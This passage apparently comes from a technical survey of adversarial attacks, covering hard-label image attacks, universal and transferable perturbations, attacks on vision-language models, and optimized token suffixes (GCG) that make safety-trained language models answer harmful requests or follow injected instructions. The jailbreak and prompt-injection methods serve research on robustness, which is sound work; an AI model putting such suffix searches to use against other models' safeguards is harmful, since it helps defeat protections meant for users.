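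Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to this method in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses a running record of its earlier steps to pick a point ahead of the current direction, where it makes the next estimate. If f is smooth and convex, the error of an idealized version after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Real networks may not meet that condition, so the attacks have to be compared by experiment. The table shows the attacks' mean distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

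| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin Transformer, 2,000 | Swin Transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| SurFree | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

Momentum clearly helped on the Swin Transformer but made little difference on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries. Restricting the directions to a subspace of 9,408 dimensions helped much more, cutting the distance by about half or more on both networks. QEBA, which has no momentum, did about as well on Inception-v4. SurFree, which is designed for attacks with few queries, beat HopSkipJump with 2,000 queries but lost to it with 10,000.

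These figures are means, which a few difficult photographs can raise considerably, so they are not comparable with the medians that Chen and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues also tried adding directions computed on substitute models, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) did. With two such models, the mean distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries fell to 9.9.

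### Searching over signs

Under an L-infinity budget, an attack can use only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Each direction is then a list of +1s and −1s. RayS, a ray-search attack from 2020, starts with all +1s and reverses the signs in one half of the list, then the other half, then each quarter, then progressively smaller blocks. It keeps a reversal if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction.

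Drawing whole lists of signs at random would fail, as other random noise does, because almost all such lists are nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

Liu and colleagues tested RayS and two successors on 200 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. ADBA compares two candidate directions with each other, which avoids most of the boundary searches. The team's own attack, DPAttack, starts from noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the photograph, then reverses signs in groups that follow the noise's patches. The last column gives the median number of queries for attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries.

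| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Within 500 | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

On ResNet-50 with the same budget, DPAttack needed about 2.5 to 3.5 times as many queries as Square Attack, which uses the model's scores. If the two sets of photographs were equally difficult, the difference is due to DPAttack having only labels. In the linear model, the same restriction increases the number of queries by a factor of 1.6.

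Much of DPAttack's speed comes from its starting point. Before any refinement, its patterned noise reached the boundary at a median L-infinity size of 0.07, close to the budget of 0.05. Plain Gaussian noise reached it at 0.34, and RayS's starting vector of +1s at 0.53. As with the random stripes in Square Attack, noise with the right structure can do much better than noise that favours no direction.

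In the same experiments, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of photographs within 5,000 queries. This is hard to believe, because Chen and colleagues had found a median perturbation of 0.017 after the same number of queries, well inside the budget of 0.05. Liu and colleagues may have run a version that minimizes Euclidean distance. The comparison among the three sign-based attacks is more trustworthy, since all of them were designed for this kind of budget.

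### Reaching a chosen class

Finding a starting point is no longer easy when the attack must produce one particular wrong label and change every pixel value by the same amount. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took directions from the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, and measured how often such a direction ever reaches a randomly chosen target class.

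| Dataset | Other image from a non-target class | Other image from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The more classes there are, the less likely a direction is to reach the target class by chance. Using an image of that class helps, but keeping only the signs discards most of the image's information, so even directions based on it usually fail to reach the class.

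GuidedRay begins with informed random sampling. It makes many varied copies of an image from the target class by cropping it, rotating it, changing its colours or adding noise, and tests the direction derived from each copy with a single query. Once a direction works, the attack switches to the sign reversals of RayS. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the sampling found a starting direction for 42% of ImageNet photographs, or 75% with ten different images of the target class, while RayS's usual starting procedure found none.

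Targeted attacks that see only the model's label often fail. Given one image of the target class and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet photographs and HopSkipJump on 35.5%, even though they could change each pixel by up to 0.2, a fifth of the full brightness range, which is easy to see. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images on an ordinary network but only 5.7% on an adversarially trained one. The other attacks that Yuan and colleagues tried on the adversarially trained network succeeded on at most 1.3%.

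### Wrong answers and query limits

A few wrong answers are enough to ruin an attack that assumes every label is correct. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced a random share of an MNIST classifier's answers with other labels. HopSkipJump's median distance to the boundary became nearly four times as long when 5% of the answers were replaced, and six times as long at 10%.

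The boundary search is the weak point. It takes about 15 halvings on a digit, so at an error rate of 5%, more than half of searches contain at least one wrong answer. An early mistake sends the search into a section of the line that doesn't contain the boundary, so the direction tests start too far from the boundary and nearly all return the same label.

The direction estimate itself tolerates noise much better. If each answer is wrong with probability ν, the number of tests needed to reach a cosine C with the normal is about

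n ≈ (π/2) × (d − 1) × C² / ((1 − C²)(1 − 2ν)²).

For a photograph with 150,528 numbers and a cosine of 0.1, this gives about 2,400 tests without noise, 2,900 if 5% of the answers are wrong and 9,600 if 25% are wrong.

PopSkipJump replaces the boundary search with one that allows for wrong answers. It maintains a probability distribution over the boundary's position and the noise level, and queries the point where the answer should be most informative. It then uses a more general version of the formula to choose the number of direction tests. Its median distance stayed the same at error rates of 0%, 5% and 10%, and at 5% and 10% it used only about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority answer took more queries and worked less well, with the distance still about twice as long at an error rate of 10%.

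Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that lengthening HopSkipJump's test step δ by several orders of magnitude did not noticeably worsen results on deterministic networks, so the bias bound is very cautious in practice. Longer steps help a lot on networks with random outputs, whose answers are least reliable right at the boundary.

Some proposed defences introduce randomness, for instance by adding noise to each image, cropping it at random or switching off random parts of the network. Against these defences, PopSkipJump found misclassified images about as close to the originals as HopSkipJump did on the same networks without the randomness. The defences increase the number of queries the attack needs, to as many as a million at high noise levels, but they barely move the decision boundary.

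Query limits are a more direct obstacle. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours, and 20,000 queries about 11 minutes. Such limits hardly affect the newest attacks on easy targets. Liu and colleagues tried DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05, and it succeeded on 75% to 100% of photographs, using about 20 queries on average.

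A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical images, which sequential searches tend to send and ordinary users rarely do. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a detector for such runs caught six earlier attacks in 95% to 100% of cases. A modified version of DPAttack avoided detection every time, but succeeded on only 43% of photographs within 100 queries.

Chen and colleagues suggest another defence: widening the boundary by letting the classifier answer "unknown" when its confidence is low. All of these attacks need to query the model close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, where such a classifier would return neither.

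## Perturbations that work across inputs and across models

Limiting queries or detecting repeated ones can stop an attack only if it queries the target many times. An attacker can avoid both defenses by computing a perturbation in advance, either one that works on most images or one that works on a substitute for the target model.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes a network's label for most photographs. The pattern has to meet two conditions:

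‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the network's label for a randomly chosen photograph x, ξ is the perturbation budget, and δ is the largest share of photographs that may keep their labels. The algorithm builds v from corrections for individual photographs.

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training photographs.
2. Add v to the next photograph. If this already changes the label, move on to another photograph.
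3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes the perturbed photograph across the decision boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

The team ran this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, and tested the resulting pattern on 50,000 others. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they limited the pattern either to a Euclidean length of 7.8 or to a change of 10/255 in each pixel value (the L-infinity limit). The last column shows how well the L-infinity pattern worked on the other five networks.

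| Network | Labels changed, L2 budget | Labels changed, L-infinity budget | Same pattern on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

These are not quite error rates, because they include photographs that the network had already got wrong.

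On CaffeNet, a random vector of length 7.8 changed only 10% of the labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need to be about ten times as long to fool the network on a typical photograph. Their estimate implies that the decision boundary is about 0.2 away from the photograph, so the universal pattern is roughly 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for a single photograph. The universal pattern loses most of the advantage of a search tailored to one image, but it still works far better than noise.

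Computing the corrections in sequence matters too. The team also computed an ordinary adversarial perturbation for each photograph separately, added these up and scaled the sum to the same length as v. This sum changed far fewer labels than v did. In the algorithm, each correction starts from a photograph that already contains the earlier ones, and photographs whose labels v already changes add nothing. Combining many independent answers was enough in the linear model of score-based attacks, but not here.

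The search takes many thousands of gradient computations, but an attacker has to do it only once. The attacker can then fool the network on a new photograph by adding the pattern to it, without any queries. A search using only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still produced a pattern for GoogLeNet that changed more than 30% of the labels on new photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a later method that needs only a few images and another that needs none.

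A network has many such patterns. Running the algorithm on the same photographs in a different order gave a different pattern each time, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. This makes the patterns hard to remove by training. The team trained VGG-F further on photographs that contained patterns from a pool of ten, then computed a new pattern for the resulting network. The new pattern changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round of the same procedure, the figure was 80.0%.

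### Why one direction works on different images

A fixed pattern would do little better than noise on most photographs if the boundary's normals at different photographs pointed in unrelated directions, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how similar the normals are. To get the normals, they computed a minimal perturbation for each of many photographs, scaled each one to length 1, and put them in a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the vectors lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values fall slowly for random vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals, which means that a subspace with few dimensions contains most of each normal.

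To test this explanation, the team drew a random vector of length 7.8 from the subspace of the 100 leading directions. This vector changed the labels of 38% of photographs not used to compute the subspace, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

A flat-boundary calculation gives nearly the same figure. To cross a boundary 0.2 away, a vector of length 7.8 must have a cosine of at least about 0.025 with the normal. In 100 dimensions, a typical cosine is 0.1, so about 40% of random directions meet this threshold. The close match is partly luck, since the normals don't lie entirely within the subspace and some photographs are much closer to the boundary than others. Under the same flat-boundary assumption, a random draw from the subspace can't reach 85%, because half of all directions point away from any given boundary.

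The algorithm does better because it chooses a direction that works for many photographs at once. On GoogLeNet, the pattern made the network give images from most classes one of a few dominant labels. The team suspects that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which a single direction could reach from many starting points.

Random sampling can therefore work if the samples come from the right subspace. Once a search has found a suitable 100-dimensional subspace, a single random perturbation from it fools the network on more than a third of new photographs.

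### From one model to another

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another with a different design or training data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested this on handwritten digits using deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

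They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Among logistic regression models, at least 94% of the adversarial inputs made for one model fooled each of the others. Among deep networks, at least 49% did. Transfer between different kinds of model varied more. Inputs made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38%. The perturbations were large, up to about a quarter of the brightness range per pixel for the gradient attacks.

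An attacker who has no substitute for the target can train one by querying the target for labels on chosen inputs and fitting a local model to them. With a logistic regression substitute trained on 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of adversarial inputs and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Later attacks needed no more queries after those 800, whereas HopSkipJump typically uses thousands per image. The test was easy in some ways, because the researchers had chosen the services' training data.

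Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made adversarial inputs from 100 ImageNet photographs using one or more of five networks, then tested them on a network not used in the search. The perturbation size below is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Perturbation | Size | Labels still correct on the untouched network |
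|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 67–86% |
| Made on one other network, small | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Made on one other network, large | 23–24 | 5–39% |
| Made on four other networks | 17–18 | 0–6% |

The small perturbations always fooled the network they were computed on but rarely fooled other networks. An attacker who can't query the target therefore needs a much larger perturbation. At that larger size, perturbations computed on one network still fooled others far more often than random noise did.

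Producing a chosen wrong label was much harder. Perturbations made on a single network produced the target label on another network in only 0% to 4% of cases. When Liu and colleagues searched for perturbations on four networks at once, a fifth network gave the target label in 11% to 46% of cases, though the perturbations were larger, at about 30. Gaussian noise never produced the target label.

They also found that the networks' gradients at the same photograph were almost perpendicular. Perturbations may still transfer, because in so many dimensions even a tiny cosine between the perturbation and the normal to another network's boundary can be enough. Changing every pixel value by 23 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 35 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1. If the other network's boundary is flat and about 0.2 away, this perturbation needs a cosine of only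 0.006 to reach it. A small perturbation, with a length of about 2, would need a cosine of 0.1. Nearly perpendicular gradients could therefore be similar enough for the large perturbations to transfer and the small ones to fail.

In two-dimensional slices through one photograph, the boundaries around the correct class lined up well across the five networks. Outside those boundaries, the networks assigned the wrong labels to different regions. Both findings help explain why an untargeted attack transfers and a targeted one usually doesn't. Still, when two networks both misclassified an image made to fool VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

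Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, which they had not queried during the search. They did not know its training data or design, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye.

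### How many directions two models share

A perturbation is more likely to transfer if the directions that fool one model overlap with those that fool another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted perpendicular directions in which a perturbation no larger than a fixed size fools a network.

The method relies on the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of directions perpendicular to each other add up to at most 1. If every direction must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them, and a suitable choice of directions reaches that limit. For a flat boundary at distance r and a perturbation budget of ε, the required cosine is r/ε, so there are about (ε/r)² directions. An attacker whose budget is five times the distance to the boundary has 25 directions to choose from.

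On two fully connected networks for MNIST, with a Euclidean budget of 5, the team found an average of 44 such directions per digit on the first network, about 25 of which also fooled the second. Random perturbations drawn from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. On two convolutional networks, the team found an average of 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred, although random perturbations from the space still fooled the second network 63% of the time. A perturbation of length 5 is large enough that it can turn one digit into another.

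Tramèr and colleagues also found that, along most of the directions they tried, two models' boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. In one test, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the boundary of a second, undefended network differed by 0.32 on average. Adversarial training of the second network increased this difference only to 0.63, so a perturbation slightly longer than needed to cross the first boundary would usually cross both.

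Some perturbations that work across models can be found without any search on a model. One attack on classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s subtracts the average image of one class from that of the other and shifts each digit along this difference by a length of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The attack uses only the training data, so at least some of the directions that work across models must come from the data.

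Adversarial perturbations don't always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues marked two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, giving them the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this cue, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two values is positive for a 7 and negative for a 3. Both classifiers were easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one didn't work on the other. On the unmarked digits, more than 60% of perturbations had transferred between them.

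### The argument that adversarial inputs use real features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks have the same weaknesses because the perturbations change patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs but that people don't notice.

Their definitions cover two classes with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

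E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small deliberate change to the input can reverse it. One example is the faint difference in overall brightness between the classes in Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard's line images. If each of 3,072 numbers is 0.01 higher in one class and 0.01 lower in the other, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per number changes the average by only about 0.001. A deliberate shift of 0.02 in every number reverses the difference. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, however faint.

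To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. A perturbed dog might be labelled "cat", for example, and still look exactly like a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

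| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that dataset, every visible dog had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test photograph wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

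In the reverse experiment, the team built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier. To study transfer, they trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also most often fooled by perturbations made on the original network, as expected if transfer depends on shared features.

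### Replies to the argument

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result. Goh tested a simpler explanation, that the perturbations had added small amounts of ordinary, visible features. He found that this contributed a little when the new labels were random, but found no evidence of it when the old class determined the new label.

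In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial inputs rarely transfer to other networks. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. The resulting inputs fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the target label 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. In the relabelling experiment, a network trained on his perturbations classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD under the same budget.

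Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which no faint feature predicts the label. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

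In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that some adversarial inputs come from such flaws, but claimed that fixing the flaws wouldn't be enough because useful non-robust features would remain. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which fits their account of transfer.

A gradient search can find errors peculiar to one network as well as errors that many networks share. The success rate on the network under attack doesn't distinguish between them, since PGD and Nakkiran's method both succeeded almost every time. Telling them apart requires a test on a second network. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses transfer in this way, as evidence against the idea that adversarial inputs are just accidental quirks of the particular solution training found.

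Researchers still disagree about what the shared features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur within larger, recognizable ones, such as parts of an object, rather than being separate statistical accidents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature should count as truly useful only if it also helps models trained by quite different methods, and concludes that non-robust features don't meet this standard. Both views are compatible with perturbations transferring between classifiers trained in similar ways.

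### Transfer to vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It usually passes each image through an encoder, a network that turns the image into lists of numbers that the language model takes as input. Many of these models use public encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. An attacker can run a gradient search on a public encoder and hope that the result also works on a commercial model.

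In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed targeted attacks that transfer between models. They perturbed a photograph until several open encoders represented it much like a different, chosen picture, both as a whole and in its parts. During the search, they varied the brightness and colour balance so that the perturbation would depend less on the details of any one encoder. In their experiments on open and commercial models, this consistently worked better than earlier transfer attacks. When an attack succeeded, a model asked to describe the photograph described something related to the chosen picture instead of what a person would see.

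Making a model produce a description related to the target is easier than making it output one exact label out of a thousand, as Liu and colleagues needed to do in 2016. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well on three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, than on open ones, and attributed this to the larger difference between the encoder used for the search and the model under attack.

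Perturbations for CLIP can also be universal. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents patterns that each carry over to new images, other CLIP encoders and other tasks. An attacker who has such a pattern doesn't need to run a search for each image or have access to the target model.

Transfer between models seems to depend on changing the input itself. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of an image's pixels with perturbations of the numbers inside a classifier's layers. Both fooled the classifier they came from, but only the pixel perturbations clearly transferred to others. Among the internal perturbations, those at the first layer transferred best. A likely reason is that separately trained networks all receive the same pixels but represent them differently internally.

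## Optimized and random token suffixes for language models

An attack on an image can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change to its input is to replace one token with another. Attacks on embeddings avoid this limit but don't produce usable text.

The usual attack on text leaves the original request unchanged and adds a suffix of 10 to 20 tokens. Researchers mostly test this on models trained to refuse harmful requests, and count the attack as successful when the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The suffix is limited only in length, so it can contain any tokens, and optimized suffixes usually look like gibberish.

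Llama-2, an open model that many of these studies use, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Changing one token in a given suffix can produce only about 640,000 others (20 positions times 31,999 alternative tokens).

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most later work builds on a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Earlier automatic searches had often failed to produce reliable attacks on text. GCG needs the model's weights, and it minimizes

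L(s) = −log p(t | q, s),

where q is the request, s is the suffix and t is a fixed text that the attacker wants the reply to begin with. A model that has started to comply usually continues.

To get a gradient, GCG represents each token of the suffix as a list of 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The number for the current token is 1, and the rest are 0. The model can also process fractions in this list, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each number. GCG uses this gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each vocabulary token took that position. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes, while a swap replaces the whole token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest swaps, and tests them by running the model.

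1. Start with an arbitrary suffix.
2. Compute the gradient, and shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions.
3. Pick 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, and run the model on each resulting suffix to measure its true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 2, 500 times in all.

A full run tests 256,000 suffixes, less than half the number needed to try every single-token swap once. The shortlist keeps 256 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so a good swap that makes the shortlist is 125 times as likely to be tested as it would be if swaps were drawn from the whole vocabulary.

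Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods in two tests. The first was to make the model output specific harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens. The second was to find a single suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests, then try it on 100 new ones.

| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B | New requests, Vicuna-7B | New requests, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
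| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ use gradients to optimize in a continuous space and then convert the result into tokens. AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG and tests as many suffixes per round, but it considers swaps at only one position, chosen in advance. GCG compares swaps at all 20 positions, which more than doubled the success rate on new requests for Llama-2.

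On Llama-2, suffixes optimized for one request at a time succeeded on 56% of requests, fewer than the single suffix optimized for 25 requests together. The loss on one target text is only a proxy for compliance, and the average loss over many requests may be a better one. Suffixes made for one request can still work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 such suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, but their strength varied widely.

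### Transfer to other models

The 2023 paper became well known mainly because its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes on open Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 388 requests. In the last column below, an attack counts as successful if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a longer suffix joining all three did.

| Target model | No suffix | Best single suffix | Any of the four |
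|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. Longer optimization didn't always help. In one run, transfer improved during the first half, then got worse even as the loss on the source models kept falling slowly, apparently because the search was fitting details of those models.

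Later studies found that suffixes transferred much less reliably between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes on Qwen3-4B for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The suffixes succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes optimized on several tasks at once succeeded 7.7% of the time. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks.

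How well a suffix transfers also depends heavily on the target model. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimized GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B. The suffixes succeeded on 43.7% of requests with that model, 79.0% with Mistral-7B and 5.8% with Gemma-7B. A suffix can therefore work better on a weakly defended model than on the one it was made for. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to a less well defended Qwen model than suffixes made on Qwen did to Llama.

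### One random suffix against an optimized one

These results don't show how much of the success is due to the search, because any string of odd tokens might confuse a model enough to make it answer. Ciosek and colleagues tested this in 2026 by adding one suffix of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary to each request. The requests came from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench.

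| Benchmark and model | One random suffix | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 49.4% |
| HarmBench, Llama-2-7B | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| JailbreakBench, Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GCG did far better on Qwen2.5-3B and moderately better on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models, it failed on every JailbreakBench request and succeeded on only 5.0% of HarmBench requests.

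The comparison is unequal because the random baseline tries one suffix per request, while GCG tests many and keeps the best at every round. How much more random draws would help depends on how success is spread across requests. If every HarmBench request had the same chance of success per draw, about a dozen random suffixes would match GCG's 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, where one draw succeeds 5.9% of the time, and three would match GCG on Llama-2-7B. If the same requests succeeded on every draw, more draws would add nothing. The chances are probably unequal, since random noise breaks a few images often and most almost never, and requests may behave the same way. A single draw per request can't show how much the chances vary.

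The GCG runs were also short, at around five seconds each on Qwen2.5-3B. That is probably far too little time to run the 256,000 tests in Zou and colleagues' settings, and a longer search might well have widened the gap.

### Random suffixes with many draws

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used a fairer baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Their RandomToken attack adds ten random tokens to the input, runs the model, and draws ten new tokens if the attack fails, for up to 1,280 attempts. They compared it with GCG on language models trained as classifiers, for example to detect spam or positive film reviews. On several of these tasks, GCG ran for ten rounds of 128 tests each, or 1,280 in total, so the two attacks ran the model about equally often, not counting GCG's ten gradient computations.

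He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused RandomToken in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, comparing 500 draws with ten rounds of GCG. The table shows attack success rates on film reviews. The defended models were adversarially trained on suffixes found by GCG.

| Model | Undefended: random | Undefended: GCG | Defended: random | Defended: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
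| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 97% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98% | 99% | 7% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 73% | 97% | 5% | 19% |

On two of the three undefended classifiers, random sampling did almost as well as GCG. With undefended image classifiers, by contrast, most predictions stay the same under hundreds of noise draws. If all the reviews were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 0.5% per draw would break 93% of them within 500 draws. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the random successes, but GCG still broke between a fifth and more than half of the reviews.

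A simplified model suggests why the gap between random and optimized inputs is smaller for text. In this model, each of the ten tokens contributes separately to the classifier's score, with effects that follow a bell curve across the vocabulary. The scores of random suffixes then also form a bell curve, and the best possible suffix scores about 13 standard deviations above the average. The equivalent figure for perturbations of a photograph is 388 when the decision boundary is flat, because the small effects of 150,528 random changes cancel almost completely, while the effects of ten random tokens cancel much less.

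The best of 1,280 random suffixes lies about 3.3 standard deviations above the average. If a classifier gives the wrong answer at 3 standard deviations, random sampling usually succeeds. If training moves that threshold to 8, a random suffix reaches it less than once in 10¹⁵ draws, but a search that improves one token at a time can still reach it. Real language models are more complicated because the effect of one token depends on the others, but the table shows the pattern that this simplified model predicts.

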